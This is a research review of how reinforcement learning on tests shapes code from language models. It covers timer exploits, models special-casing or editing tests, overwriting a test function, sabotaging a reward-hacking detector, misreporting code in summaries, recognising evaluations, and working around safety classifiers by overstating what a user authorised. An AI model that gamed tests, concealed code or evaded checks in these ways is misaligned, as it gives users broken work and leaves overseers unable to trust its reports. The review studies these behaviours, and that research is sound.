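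With these changes and a correction that stabilised training, the share of level 2 programs at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch rose from 5.6% before reinforcement learning to 20.0% after. Of AutoTriton's programs, 30.6% at least matched PyTorch's speed, but only 9.2% were at least 1.2 times as fast.

### Programs that fooled the timer

A model can cheat on a kernel benchmark without leaving inert code. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for speed and found that it exploited the timer. A GPU can process several queues of work, called streams, at once, and KernelBench timed only the main one. In 82 of 250 programs (32.8%), the trained model moved work to additional streams, so the timer stopped while the GPU was still computing. This produced an apparent overall speedup of 18 times.

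Users on GitHub found another trick in the team's code. The program returned a placeholder instead of a result and multiplied the matrices only when the correctness check read the placeholder, after the timer had stopped. Other programs reduced the size of the problem, or stored earlier results and returned them when a new input occupied the same memory address.

The CUDA-L1 team changed the timer to wait for every stream and required a program to return a finished result. A second model used a growing database of known tricks to inspect any answer whose reward jumped suddenly. The published version has an average speedup of 3.12 times and a median of 1.42 times.

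Unlike an uncalled kernel, both the delayed multiplication and the work on the extra streams produce the program's answer, so deleting either would make the program fail. The 32.8% therefore measures reward hacking, not the rate of inert code.

Designers of newer benchmarks still have to guard against such tricks. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) describes a program that computed the right answer in its first run, which the evaluator checked, but did no work in the timed repetitions. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) demonstrates the extra-stream trick again. Its evaluator runs each kernel inside a complete AI system, where later steps use the kernel's output immediately.

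### How far training caused the decoys

Deleting the uncalled kernel from an AutoTriton answer would lower its reward from 1 to 0, even though every output would stay the same. Decoy kernels therefore differ from most introns, which can be deleted without changing the program's own fitness. The kernel studies show that training can favour inert code when a checker tests for its presence, but not that useless code accumulates when it has no effect on the reward.

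The two processes should also produce different amounts of code. Adding introns can keep improving an evolved program's protection from crossover, but one decoy is enough to pass the check, and a second adds no reward. This kind of reward therefore does not favor programs that keep growing. None of these studies counted the decoys in each program, so this prediction is untested.

Inadequate kernels can also arise without reinforcement learning. They became more common in KernelLLM's programs after supervised fine-tuning alone, probably because of its training data, KernelBook, which a compiler generated. In one KernelBook example, the task is a convolution, but a library routine does the convolution and the Triton kernel only adds a constant to each channel afterwards. That kernel does some real work, so KernelLLM probably learned from such examples to delegate the main computation, which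 is a different fault from writing kernels that never run.

AutoTriton's supervised examples also came partly from a compiler, which complicates the comparison with its original model. Woo and colleagues compared the model before any kernel training with the model after both stages, so their result doesn't show how much of the difference came from imitation and how much from reinforcement learning. The count of missing markers does separate the stages, but it measures how often the model omitted a kernel, not how often it wrote a useless one. The main evidence that reinforcement learning is a cause is therefore the AutoTriton run without supervised fine-tuning, and the paper describes that run's outcome only in words.

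The incentive to write decoys also depends on how well the model can write real kernels. Under Baronio and colleagues' formula, a program that runs the PyTorch reference behind a decoy would earn 1.3 if no other check caught it, while a real kernel that runs twice as fast as PyTorch would earn 2.3. A reward for speed therefore discourages decoys once a model can write fast kernels. AutoTriton's reward ignored speed, so a decoy and a fast kernel both earned 1.

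Most of the models in these experiments were small and rarely beat PyTorch, but newer models often do. Yu and colleagues report that CUDA Agent, a 2026 system trained with reinforcement learning, was faster than standard PyTorch on 99% of level 1 tasks. PyTorch's optimising compiler is harder to beat. Before it was trained on kernels, GPT-5 outperformed the compiler on only 14.8% of the problems that Tehrani and colleagues used, so a decoy could still do as well as many of the model's genuine attempts.

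Some designers still check for missing kernels as well as measuring speed. The kernel-writing agents in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) get no credit for a program that contains no CUDA kernel or uses existing libraries for every operation.

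## Training on ordinary programming tasks: when rewards add or remove surplus code

Decoy kernels spread because a checker looked for a marker, but everyday programming tasks usually come with tests and no such marker. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, finds that rewards for writing code from a description are all based on whether the code works. Such a reward gives a model no obvious reason to pad its programs, yet models still write a good deal of code that no test requires. The clearest measurements come from bug fixing, where researchers can know in advance how small a correct fix is.

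### Sixty lines for a one-line bug

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, took 400 short Python functions with known solutions and broke each one with one or two small changes, such as replacing `<` with `<=`. They kept a broken function only if it failed its tests. Undoing those changes gives a known minimal repair. Half of these repairs alter a single token, and none changes more than two lines. A model over-edits when it fixes the bug but changes more code than the minimal repair does.

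The measure of over-editing is the excess edit distance:

*E*(*M*) = *d*(*M*, *C*) − *d*(*G*, *C*).

Here *C* is the broken function, *G* the known repair and *M* the model's version. The distance *d* between two versions is the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. Comments and formatting do not count. Suppose the broken function has 100 tokens and the known repair replaces one of them, so the distance between them is 0.01. If the model makes the same repair but also replaces 20 other tokens, its version has a distance of 0.21 and an excess of 0.20. If it instead makes the repair and adds 100 new tokens, the distance is 101/200 and the excess is about 0.50.

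In one task, the bug was an off-by-one boundary, and a one-line change made all five tests pass. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. The new lines checked the input, converted number types, masked missing values and resampled a curve, and no test required any of it. Much of this looks like dormant code, since a check for missing values does nothing until a value is missing. Zhu and colleagues gave the same function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60, so the task did not require a long answer.

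A repair can have a large excess distance without containing surplus code, because the model may have replaced working lines with different working lines or found another valid fix. To check, a human annotator examined 100 passing repairs with a high excess distance and judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternative fixes and four were unclear.

The researchers also had GPT-5.5 sort 530 of the most heavily edited repairs into categories, which could overlap, according to what the models had done. About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, the category closest to dormant code. About 63% solved the task again in a different way, which replaces code and doesn't necessarily leave any surplus. Another 35% changed what the function returned or did. In one case, the original function wrote one record per line and the repaired one wrote a single list, but the tests still passed.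 The excess distance therefore measures how much a model changed, and only a deletion test could show how much of the resulting code the program needs.

A short instruction reduces over-editing considerably. When Zhu and colleagues asked models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess distance fell from 0.195 to 0.131 across 50 combinations of model and settings, with a drop in every combination. The share of bugs fixed rose by 2.3 percentage points, so the extra edits were evidently not helping the models pass. With Qwen3-14B, an instruction to change at most three lines cut the excess from 0.123 to 0.024 without lowering the pass rate.

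A general request for better code can instead make the code longer and add maintainability problems. *Beyond Passing Tests*, Prashank Kadam's review of code-improvement methods, also reports new experiments with four models. When the prompt named the quality to aim for and the model had a single attempt, solutions became 9 to 14% longer and contained about 4 to 7 more maintainability problems per thousand lines, as counted by a static analyser. The model may be adding things that only look like quality, which it has less reason to do when asked to preserve existing code.

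### Training a model to make smaller repairs

Zhu and colleagues next tried to make small repairs a habit. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on about 4,100 broken programs and tested it on familiar kinds of bug and on 20 kinds that it had not seen in training. In the reinforcement learning version, the model wrote 16 repairs for each program, and each repair earned

*r*(*M*) = 0.1 − *E*(*M*) if it passed the tests, and −0.2 if it failed.

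A passing repair as small as the known one earns 0.1. One with an excess of 0.25 earns −0.15, which is still more than a failing repair earns. A passing repair with an excess above 0.3 earns less than a failing one. Unlike a reward based only on tests, the formula also lets the model learn when all 16 repairs pass, because the smaller ones score above average and the larger ones below.

The next table compares this with three other ways to train the same model. The first, imitation, is supervised fine-tuning on the known minimal repairs. In the second, the model imitated its own smallest passing repairs, and in the third it learned to prefer its smallest passing repair to its largest. The last column shows the change on LiveCodeBench, a general programming benchmark.

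| Training | Familiar bugs: fixed, excess | New kinds of bug: fixed, excess | LiveCodeBench, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of minimal repairs | 93%, 0.002 | 46%, −0.008 | −14.9 |
| Imitation of own smallest repairs | 78%, 0.100 | 78%, 0.107 | −6.9 |
| Preference for smallest repair | 75%, 0.021 | 79%, 0.092 | −4.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80%, 0.046 | 78%, 0.050 | +0.6 |

The model trained to imitate the minimal repairs overfitted, learning to undo the kinds of bug in its training data but fixing fewer than half of the others. Its excess distance on new bugs was tiny, but this counts only the repairs that passed, so it is a poor measure of the model's usefulness. Reinforcement learning kept repairs small on new bugs without harming general ability. On real bugs in Java, a language absent from the training, it nearly halved the model's excess distance, from 0.114 to 0.060, while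 the share of bugs fixed stayed at about 7%.

Making small edits seems to be a preference more than a skill. Zhu and colleagues got almost the same result by training only a small set of added weights. That fits the earlier view that reinforcement learning shifts the balance between habits a model already has.

The effect depended on the reward. A version of the model trained only to pass tests fixed 73.5% of the new bugs with an average excess of 0.189, compared with 78.2% and 0.050 under the reward above. The penalty in that reward therefore removed most of the extra editing without reducing correctness. When the researchers added a penalty for cognitive complexity, a score based on branches and nesting, the repairs became even more complex than after tests-only training. They suspect that the score is too coarse for such small repairs.

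The experiment does not show that training on tests alone caused the over-editing, because Zhu and colleagues do not report how the untrained model did on the same evaluation. On a different evaluation, with a single bug per program, the untrained model had an excess of 0.089, and training with the edit penalty lowered that to 0.024. The two evaluations differ in difficulty, so the 0.189 is not comparable with the 0.089.

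A penalty on edits can also discourage a model from attempting repairs it cannot yet do reliably. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies its penalty only to correct repairs, and only when enough of the attempts at that program have succeeded. The penalty depends on how much the repair changes the broken program, so it doesn't require a known minimal fix, which is rarely available for real bugs.

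### Rewards for clean code

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewarded the quality of whole programs in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*. Their first reward depended only on an analyser finding no defects. This produced the empty programs mentioned earlier, since a program without code has no defects to find. They then combined the analyser's result with the share of tests passed.

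Their comparison of rewards comes closer than any other to a before-and-after measurement of untidy code. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes with each reward, then ran two automatic checks on the models' programs. One check, based on the type checker MyPy, looked for maintainability problems such as missing type annotations. The other looked for SQL injection, a flaw that lets a user insert commands into a database query. The table gives the percentage of programs that passed each check.

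| Check and model size | Before training | Tests only | Quality only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability, 0.5 billion | 22 | 17 | 100 | 96 |
| Maintainability, 3 billion | 14 | 15 | 94 | 93 |
| Maintainability, 7 billion | 16 | 15 | 94 | 92 |
| SQL injection, 0.5 billion | 54 | 5 | 100 | 89 |
| SQL injection, 3 billion | 46 | 8 | 100 | 100 |
| SQL injection, 7 billion | 88 | 6 | 100 | 100 |

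Tests-only training hardly changed maintainability in the two larger models, as the covariance rule predicts for a feature unrelated to passing. On the database tasks, however, safe programs all but disappeared, although the reward did not measure safety. The share of programs that passed the tests rose at every model size. Yao and colleagues do not explain the size of the drop in safe programs. Queries built by pasting in the user's text may have passed more often on these tasks, in which case the rule would predict the drop too.

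This result suggests the opposite of bloat. Protection against injection matters only when someone enters a malicious input, just as a guard against a missing rate matters only when the rate is missing. Training on tests that never include such inputs can remove precautions from programs as well as leave surplus code in them.

The quality-only column should be read with caution because an empty program passes both checks. On the general programming tasks, the quality-only reward reduced the smallest model's share of correct programs from 20% to 4%, while the two larger models each lost only about three percentage points. This resembles kernel training, where models took shortcuts when they could not yet do the task properly.

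Kadam reviewed 628 studies and found that, across training methods, rewards for quality alone tend to produce trivial or empty code. The reinforcement learning methods that avoid this also reward correctness. But in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained four models with a static checker as the only reward, and three of them passed more tests overall. One went from 70.1% to 73.8% on a standard benchmark. The study measured only test results, so it doesn't show whether the programs also became tidier.

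### What a dead-code finder removes and what it misses

One experiment put a penalty on dead code directly into the reward. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, combined several analysers, including Vulture, which looks for unused functions, variables and imports. Each finding adds to a total *W* according to its severity, from 0.5 for a remark to 10 for a critical fault. The quality score is 1/(1 + *W*), and the whole reward is

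*r* = 0.2 · format + 0.3 · tests + 0.5 · quality,

where each part runs from 0 to 1.

The first finding lowers the reward by far the most. A correct program with one low-severity finding has a quality score of 0.5 and a total reward of 0.75. Removing that finding would raise the reward to 1. In a program with ten such findings, removing one raises the reward by less than 0.005. The reward therefore gives a much stronger incentive to remove the last finding from a nearly clean program than to start cleaning up a program with many.

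The reward is also higher for a program that fails every test but triggers no findings (0.70) than for a correct program with one medium-severity finding (0.64). The weakest of the three models in the experiment, with 1 billion parameters, had a lower correctness score than a control trained without the quality reward (0.217 against 0.305), although its quality score was higher. The two 3-billion-parameter models scored higher than their controls on both correctness and quality.

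For one of those larger models, Robeyns and Aitchison showed people pairs of programs without saying which training had produced each one. The judges preferred the program from the quality-trained model in 78.6% of 159 comparisons. That model's programs were also shorter on average, so the reward did not improve quality by adding surplus code.

A printed example shows what the reward could and couldn't remove. The task is to add up the numbers at certain positions in a list, namely 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. The control model's program imports a mathematics library that it never uses. It also catches an error for positions beyond the end of the list, although its loop collects only positions inside the list. Both are inert. The quality-trained model wrote neither of them. In simplified form, its program is:

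```python
def solution(numbers: list[int]) -> int:
    if not numbers:
        return 0
    positions, p, q = set(), 0, 1
    while p < len(numbers):
        positions.add(p)
        p, q = q, p + q
    return sum(numbers[i] for i in positions)
```

The new check for an empty list is also inert, because without it the loop would collect no positions and the sum would still be 0. A tool that searches for unused names cannot detect this. In this one example, training removed the surplus code that the analysers could detect and added some that they could not.

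Kadam's re-evaluation points to a similar limit on a larger scale. He trained two versions of Google's Gemma 4, rewarding code that passed the tests and produced no analyser findings. When the best of four answers was chosen for both the trained and untrained models, the trained models' code had about a third fewer maintainability problems per thousand lines. But cognitive complexity did not change measurably, and a language model's readability ratings differed little.

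Speed follows the same pattern as tidiness. *RLPF* (2026) found that 36.6% of the correct programs from a model trained only for correctness were no faster than the baseline, compared with 15.0% when the reward also included performance. In all these experiments, the direction of change depended on what the reward measured. Penalties on edits made repairs smaller, and penalties on unused names favoured programs without them. When the reward covered only tests, other features of the code shifted toward whatever happened to accompany passing.

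### Cleaner code from more capable models

In Kadam's comparison of thirteen current models, those that solved more problems in recent programming contests had fewer maintainability problems per thousand lines, with a correlation of −0.96. This is the opposite of what we might expect if training on tests steadily filled programs with clutter, since developers train the most capable models heavily on such tasks. Security also improved with capability, but efficiency hardly did.

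This is good evidence against a simple version of the bloat hypothesis, in which better test results always come with messier code. It is weaker evidence about inert code. The models differ in size, data and every stage of training, and some developers may reward tidiness directly. Padding that triggers no warnings can also lower the number of problems per thousand lines by making the program longer.

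In the over-editing results, a model could fix most bugs and still change more code than necessary. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting fixed 82% of the bugs with an average excess distance of 0.299, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 fixed 91% with an average of 0.075. The better-performing model made the smaller edits in this pair, but greater capability does not guarantee this, since larger models in the Qwen2.5-Coder family did not consistently make smaller repairs.

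### The missing before-and-after count

Nobody appears to have published a count of inert code in one model's programs before and after training on tests alone, but a few studies come close. Yao and colleagues compared a model before and after such training, but their check mostly concerns types. Robeyns and Aitchison used a dead-code finder, but they compared two trained models and did not report dead code separately. *Beyond pass@k* (2026) finds that models trained in different ways write executable code of broadly similar length, but length doesn't show what the code does.

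Kadam's review helps explain the gap. Of 124 studies that tried to improve code quality through training, only 15 measured any aspect of quality other than the one they targeted.

The missing experiment could run as follows.

1. Train three copies of an open model on the same tasks. One copy earns rewards for passing tests and one earns random rewards. The last earns the test reward minus a charge for code that can be deleted without failing a test.
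2. Give these copies and the original model a set of new tasks, with several attempts at each, and keep the tasks that all four can solve.
3. Delete statements from every passing program, singly and in groups, for as long as the tests still pass. Deleting in groups catches instructions that cancel each other out.
4. Restore the deleted pieces one group at a time and run the program on thousands of additional inputs. A piece that changes an output is dormant, and one that never does is probably inert.

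If three of a program's 20 statements can be removed, but one of them acts on an additional input, then that statement is dormant (5% of the program) and the other two are inert (10%). Reporting the two percentages separately matters because the database results suggest that dormant precautions might decline even if inert code does not.

If inert code increased only in the copy trained on tests, that would suggest the reward caused the increase. The original model's attempts would then show whether programs with more inert code already passed more often before training. The other two copies are the controls described earlier. The copy trained on random rewards shows what the training algorithm does by itself, and the copy trained with the penalty shows whether the surplus code was helping.

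None of this requires a large laboratory. Zhu and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter model for 100 steps in about three hours on eight GPUs. Yao and colleagues have trained three models on tests alone, and the originals are openly available. Applying the last two steps to programs from those models would give a first answer without new training.

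## Code that behaves differently under test

Charles Ofria studies evolution in populations of self-copying computer programs, known as digital organisms. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes an experiment in which he tried to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so that he could see how they cope with frequent mutations. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

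Replication rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise again. Organisms could speed up by performing certain tasks on their inputs, and the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The population had evolved to halt replication when those inputs appeared, so mutants passed the test and then replicated quickly outside it. Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs like those in the normal one. This helped, but the organisms evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of appearing slow in the test. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

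For selection to produce this result, the test had to differ from the normal environment in a way that a program could detect, and some mutants had to respond to the difference by chance. The process also needed feedback from outside the test, since the code for fast replication was dormant during the test and spread because of what it did afterwards. The organisms did not need to understand that they were in a test, and Ofria had not rewarded hiding.

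Programs written by language models can mislead a tester in three ways. The code can exploit a test by recognising its inputs or replacing the test itself. It can be accompanied by a false account of what it does. It can also contain a planted function that waits for a trigger, like the free-parcel branch in the earlier example. Researchers have shown that reinforcement learning can produce test exploits without prompting. Trained models also misreport their code unprompted, but it is less clear that training causes this. Nobody appears to have shown that training on test results alone produces planted functions.

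### Special-casing

Special-casing means writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers instead of solving the problem. The parcel function had to return 11 euros for 2 kilograms and 105 euros for 30 kilograms, at a rate of 3 euros. This version passes both tests:

```python
def shipping_fee(kg, rates):
    if kg == 30:
        return 105.0
    return 5 + rates["standard"] * kg
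```

A 40-kilogram parcel should cost 135 euros, but this function charges 125. The special case is the reverse of dormant code, because it takes effect in the tests and almost nowhere else. A coverage tool would count every line as executed, and deleting the branch would make a test fail.

Special-casing can also leave inert code behind. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected programs that Qwen3-8B wrote under prompts permitting shortcuts. In about 150 attempts, the model took a shortcut but its program still passed the hidden tests. Nearly all of these programs contained a working routine plus extra branches for the visible test inputs. Deleting the branches would probably change nothing, since the routine solves the problem without them. Under a neutral prompt, the model took shortcuts of any kind in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts.

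A program can exploit a test without detecting that it is being tested. GenProg, a genetic programming system that repairs bugs, once had to fix a sorting program whose tests checked only that the output was in order. It evolved a version that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. That version behaves the same way outside the tests, so anyone who used it would notice the fault at once. A special case for the test inputs is harder to notice because the program may also work on the examples that people try first.

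In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models cheat when tests contradict the written specification. They altered the tests of existing tasks, for example by changing one expected answer from 2 to 3, so that no program that followed the specification could pass. They told the models to follow the specification, so any pass was evidence of cheating. With one expected answer changed, GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks based on real repositories but 2.9% of short programming puzzles.

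On those repository tasks, OpenAI's models mostly special-cased the tests, while Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the test files despite being told not to. Other programs changed a function's answer based on how many times it had been called, or returned an object that counted as equal to anything. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero but also lowered scores on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only prevented edits but not special-casing. In a version with directly contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% when it could stop and ask for human help.

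Wording also affects how often models cheat, and newer models differ in how they respond to it. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for another set of impossible coding problems. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tentative tests of two later models in a honeypot, an environment with a deliberate opportunity to cheat. The table shows the share of attempts in which each model cheated. Rates from different tests are not comparable.

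| Model | Test | Change to the prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | ImpossibleBench puzzles | Stricter instructions | 92% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Impossible coding problems | Instruction against hacking | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Impossible coding problems | Instruction against hacking | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Honeypot | Statement that this is a benchmark | 57% | 53% |
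| Claude Fable 5.2 | Honeypot | Statement that this is a benchmark | 34% | 7% |

In the honeypot, Fable 5.2 wrote different programs depending on whether the prompt mentioned a benchmark. That differs from writing one program that acts differently under test, but it makes low cheating rates harder to interpret. Across peralice's whole benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. If Fable 5.2 often recognises benchmarks without being told, its cheating rate in ordinary work could be higher.

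Anthropic's own tests suggest that models often recognize when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company examined the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards. In 43% of audit transcripts, Anthropic linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.

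Cheating can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate of any public model tested by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates how long a human would need for the tasks that a model can complete. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the attempts in which the model cheated.

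### Tests that accept wrong programs

Special-casing earns a reward only if the tests fail to catch it. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked language models to write patches that pass a task's tests without fixing the bug. Rajan ran each passing patch and the reference fix on the same inputs and counted a task as hackable if the two behaved differently on at least one. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote such patches for 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%) from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. In R2E-Gym, a public training set, two to four of 16 tasks were hackable.

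The rate depends heavily on the attacker and the definition. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it rose to 57.8% on SWE-bench Verified, or 21.8% if the difference had to appear on an input mentioned in the bug report. These attackers saw the start of the reference fix, which a model in training would not. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 hacked 32% of the tasks. One patch in the audit checked which functions had called it and skipped the fix only when it was called from the two test functions.

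Such attacks show what the tests permit, but the attackers were trying to cheat, so Rajan also examined attempts that had passed the tests and that another team had used to train an open coding agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B. Of 873 patches that differed from the reference fix, 19.4% gave a different result on a case that the bug report described. Many of these differences were harmless, such as a change in the order of results. A language model judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong. The corresponding figure was 5.4% for attempts from R2E-Gym, and a similar audit of a recent NVIDIA dataset found 2.3%.

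At least two of the wrong patches in SWE-agent-LM-32B's training data treated the test as a special case. One skipped the exact path that the test checked. Another identified the test's random seeds from the state of the random number generator, then returned answers from a table. Like Ofria's organisms, it used its inputs to tell the test from normal use. A model trained to imitate these attempts may learn to do the same, although one example among thousands would probably have little effect.

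Better tests reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the original benchmark's 731 tasks. Rajan then attacked 100 of the remaining tasks and found that 23 were still hackable. One accepted patch added a security option that was supposed to reject untrusted arguments but rejected only the two in the tests.

Tests can also reject correct programs. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from the training set SWE-Gym and found that the tests for 1,091 of them (48%) rejected a valid alternative fix, although the two groups of models doing the audit disagreed about 128 of these. An agent that finds such a fix is in a similar position to a model facing ImpossibleBench, because it earns nothing for its honest solution but would earn the full reward for code written to fit the tests.

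In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied the effect of training on permissive tests in a preregistered experiment, fixing the main analyses before collecting the data. Zhang trained a Qwen coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python tasks. Five runs used the original tests, about three per task, and another five used a different set with about 105 per task.

After 400 training steps, the models trained with the larger set of tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher on new tasks than those trained with the original tests. The upper bound on this gap was 0.75 points, half the loss that the plan had set as acceptable (1.5 points). Still, the original tests had rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the extra tests, and an audit confirmed that about 48% of these were wrong.

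The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests did not grow during training, and the untrained model already produced the same errors. In the largest category, Zhang found 55 distinct wrong programs, none of which showed signs of deliberate cheating. Training on these tests apparently rewarded mistakes the model was already making and did not teach it to look for loopholes.

This differs from Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, where rewarding a chosen phrase could make accuracy collapse. The covariance rule may explain the difference. Their phrase earned a reward on every problem, so training could strengthen a single habit. In Zhang's experiment, each task accepted different mistakes, and there was no reason to expect a mistake that passed one task's tests to pass another's. Zhang's result also covers only small models and short tasks.

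### Test overwriting without a prompt

A loophole that works on every task is more dangerous. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming puzzles with such a loophole. The model could bypass the evaluation by redefining `run_tests()`, the function that checked its answer. Passing the tests earned 3 points, and code that compiled earned 0.5.

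In runs with no monitor to discourage cheating, Wong and colleagues found that a model trained with reinforcement learning learned to overwrite the test function, although the prompt did not mention this loophole. Earlier experiments had often used prompts, fine-tuning or length penalties to encourage cheating, but this one used none of them. The researchers classed a model as reward hacking once its responses exploited the loophole more often than they solved the problem. The result is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can make a test exploit common without anyone suggesting it.

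When hacking took over, the model was solving about 35% of the problems, so an honest attempt earned about 0.35 · 3 = 1.05 points from the tests on average, while overwriting the tests earned 3. GRPO gives rare successes more weight, so it reinforces the first exploits even more strongly. If one of a puzzle's 16 answers overwrites the tests and the other 15 compile but fail, the answer that overwrites them has an advantage of 3.87.

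Including easier puzzles in training reduced hacking, as the kernel experiments would suggest. On an easy puzzle, an honest answer usually earns the same reward as an exploit, so the exploit has little advantage.

### From cheating on tests to sabotaging code

Learning to cheat on tests may also affect how a model behaves on other tasks. In an experiment reported in 2025, Anthropic researchers first trained a model on synthetic documents that described ways to cheat, such as calling `sys.exit(0)` to end a program before its tests can fail. They then applied reinforcement learning in programming environments from Anthropic's production training that were vulnerable to these tricks.

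After the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in situations unrelated to those environments. In one evaluation, it worked as a coding agent on a safety research project and had to help build a detector for reward hacking. In 12% of attempts, it sabotaged the code, without being asked to, in ways that would have made the detector less effective.

The controls suggest that cheating caused the misbehaviour. The synthetic documents did not increase misbehaviour by themselves, and neither did reinforcement learning in the same environments with a penalty for cheating. But the model in the main result had already read about the tricks, so the result doesn't show that a model would go from discovering a loophole to sabotaging code without help.

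Preventing the cheating was one remedy. Safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in chat but left problems in agentic work. More varied safety training was more effective. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it continued to cheat, but most of the spread to other behaviour disappeared. This suggests that the spread depends partly on whether the model has learned to treat cheating as misconduct.

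If so, the mistakes in Zhang's experiment may be less harmful in this respect because they looked like honest attempts. Zhang raises this possibility but does not test it.

Cheating does not always spread in this way. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, two models Anthropic had released, showed no misalignment on the same evaluations, although both cheated on ImpossibleBench. Claude Mythos Preview cheated on more than a third of its impossible coding problems when it had no instruction against hacking, but *Reward Hacking* reports that Anthropic saw no clear cases of deceptive actions unrelated to the task.

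### Code that misreports itself

Fable 5.2's attempts on peralice's benchmark included clear examples of concealed code. The numbers in the model's explanations of its solutions differed slightly from those in the code, and the difference materially changed what the solutions did. At first, peralice believed the explanations and suspected that the automatic graders were mistaken.

The rate of such misreporting varies greatly between models. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports figures from the system card Anthropic published with those models in June. In a test of code summaries, Fable 5 was dishonest 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Decoder's report on GPT-5.6 Sol describes more active concealment, in which the model extracted hidden solutions and then tried to hide that it had done so.

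Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task. During internal use, however, it sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, in some cases by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases, together with those in which it launched other agents without permission checks, made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task and had no separate goal.

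These reports do not compare the trained models with versions from before reinforcement learning, so they do not show that the training caused the misreporting. A reward based only on tests does not depend on the agent's summary, so it does not directly encourage false summaries. If a person or another model also judges the work, a flattering summary could raise the reward, and by the covariance rule such summaries would then become more common.

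*Dating App CEO Accuses Claude of Secretly Stripping Skin-Tone Preferences* (Faisal, 2026) reports the most prominent recent allegation of undisclosed code. Jake Kozloski, chief executive of the matchmaking company Keeper, says that Claude, against his engineers' instructions, added rules to Keeper's code that treated skin tone as a protected field. In a test he published, a member had marked light skin and blue eyes as very important, and the program discarded both preferences. Keeper estimates that the rules affected about 6.5% of members who had written preferences about looks.

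Anthropic denies training Claude to sabotage users' work and attributes some of the recent complaints to overcaution (Levytam, 2026, *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work*). Kozloski's evidence comes from his company's tests and an audit by Google's Gemini 4 Neon, so it doesn't establish why Claude would have added the rules. Even if overcaution explains the rules, they would count as concealed code if Claude did not report them. They would also be dormant in any test without a skin-tone preference.

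Developers can also choose to include hidden behaviour. Levytam reports that Anthropic removed undisclosed research safeguards from Fable 5 in June 2026. Selection by tests cannot explain these restrictions, because the company added them deliberately.

### Planted functions

A planted function would be the closest counterpart to the behaviour of Ofria's organisms, but ordinary training on tests lacks the feedback that made their behaviour spread. Organisms that replicated quickly outside the test left more descendants. In reinforcement learning on tests, the reward depends only on how a program performs in the tests, so what the program might do later has no effect on the model's weights. A planted function could therefore spread only by chance or by occurring alongside code that helps pass the tests.

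When training checks a program in more than one way, the program can score better by behaving differently in each check, as the kernel program did by skipping its computation in one mode. Wong and colleagues found that penalising what a detector flags can also lower the detector's score without removing the behaviour. Both cases are closer to Ofria's experiment than training on a single set of tests is, though neither amounts to a planted function.

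Current models could probably write planted functions if asked. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it has tested at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic found no overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception when it monitored the model's internal use.

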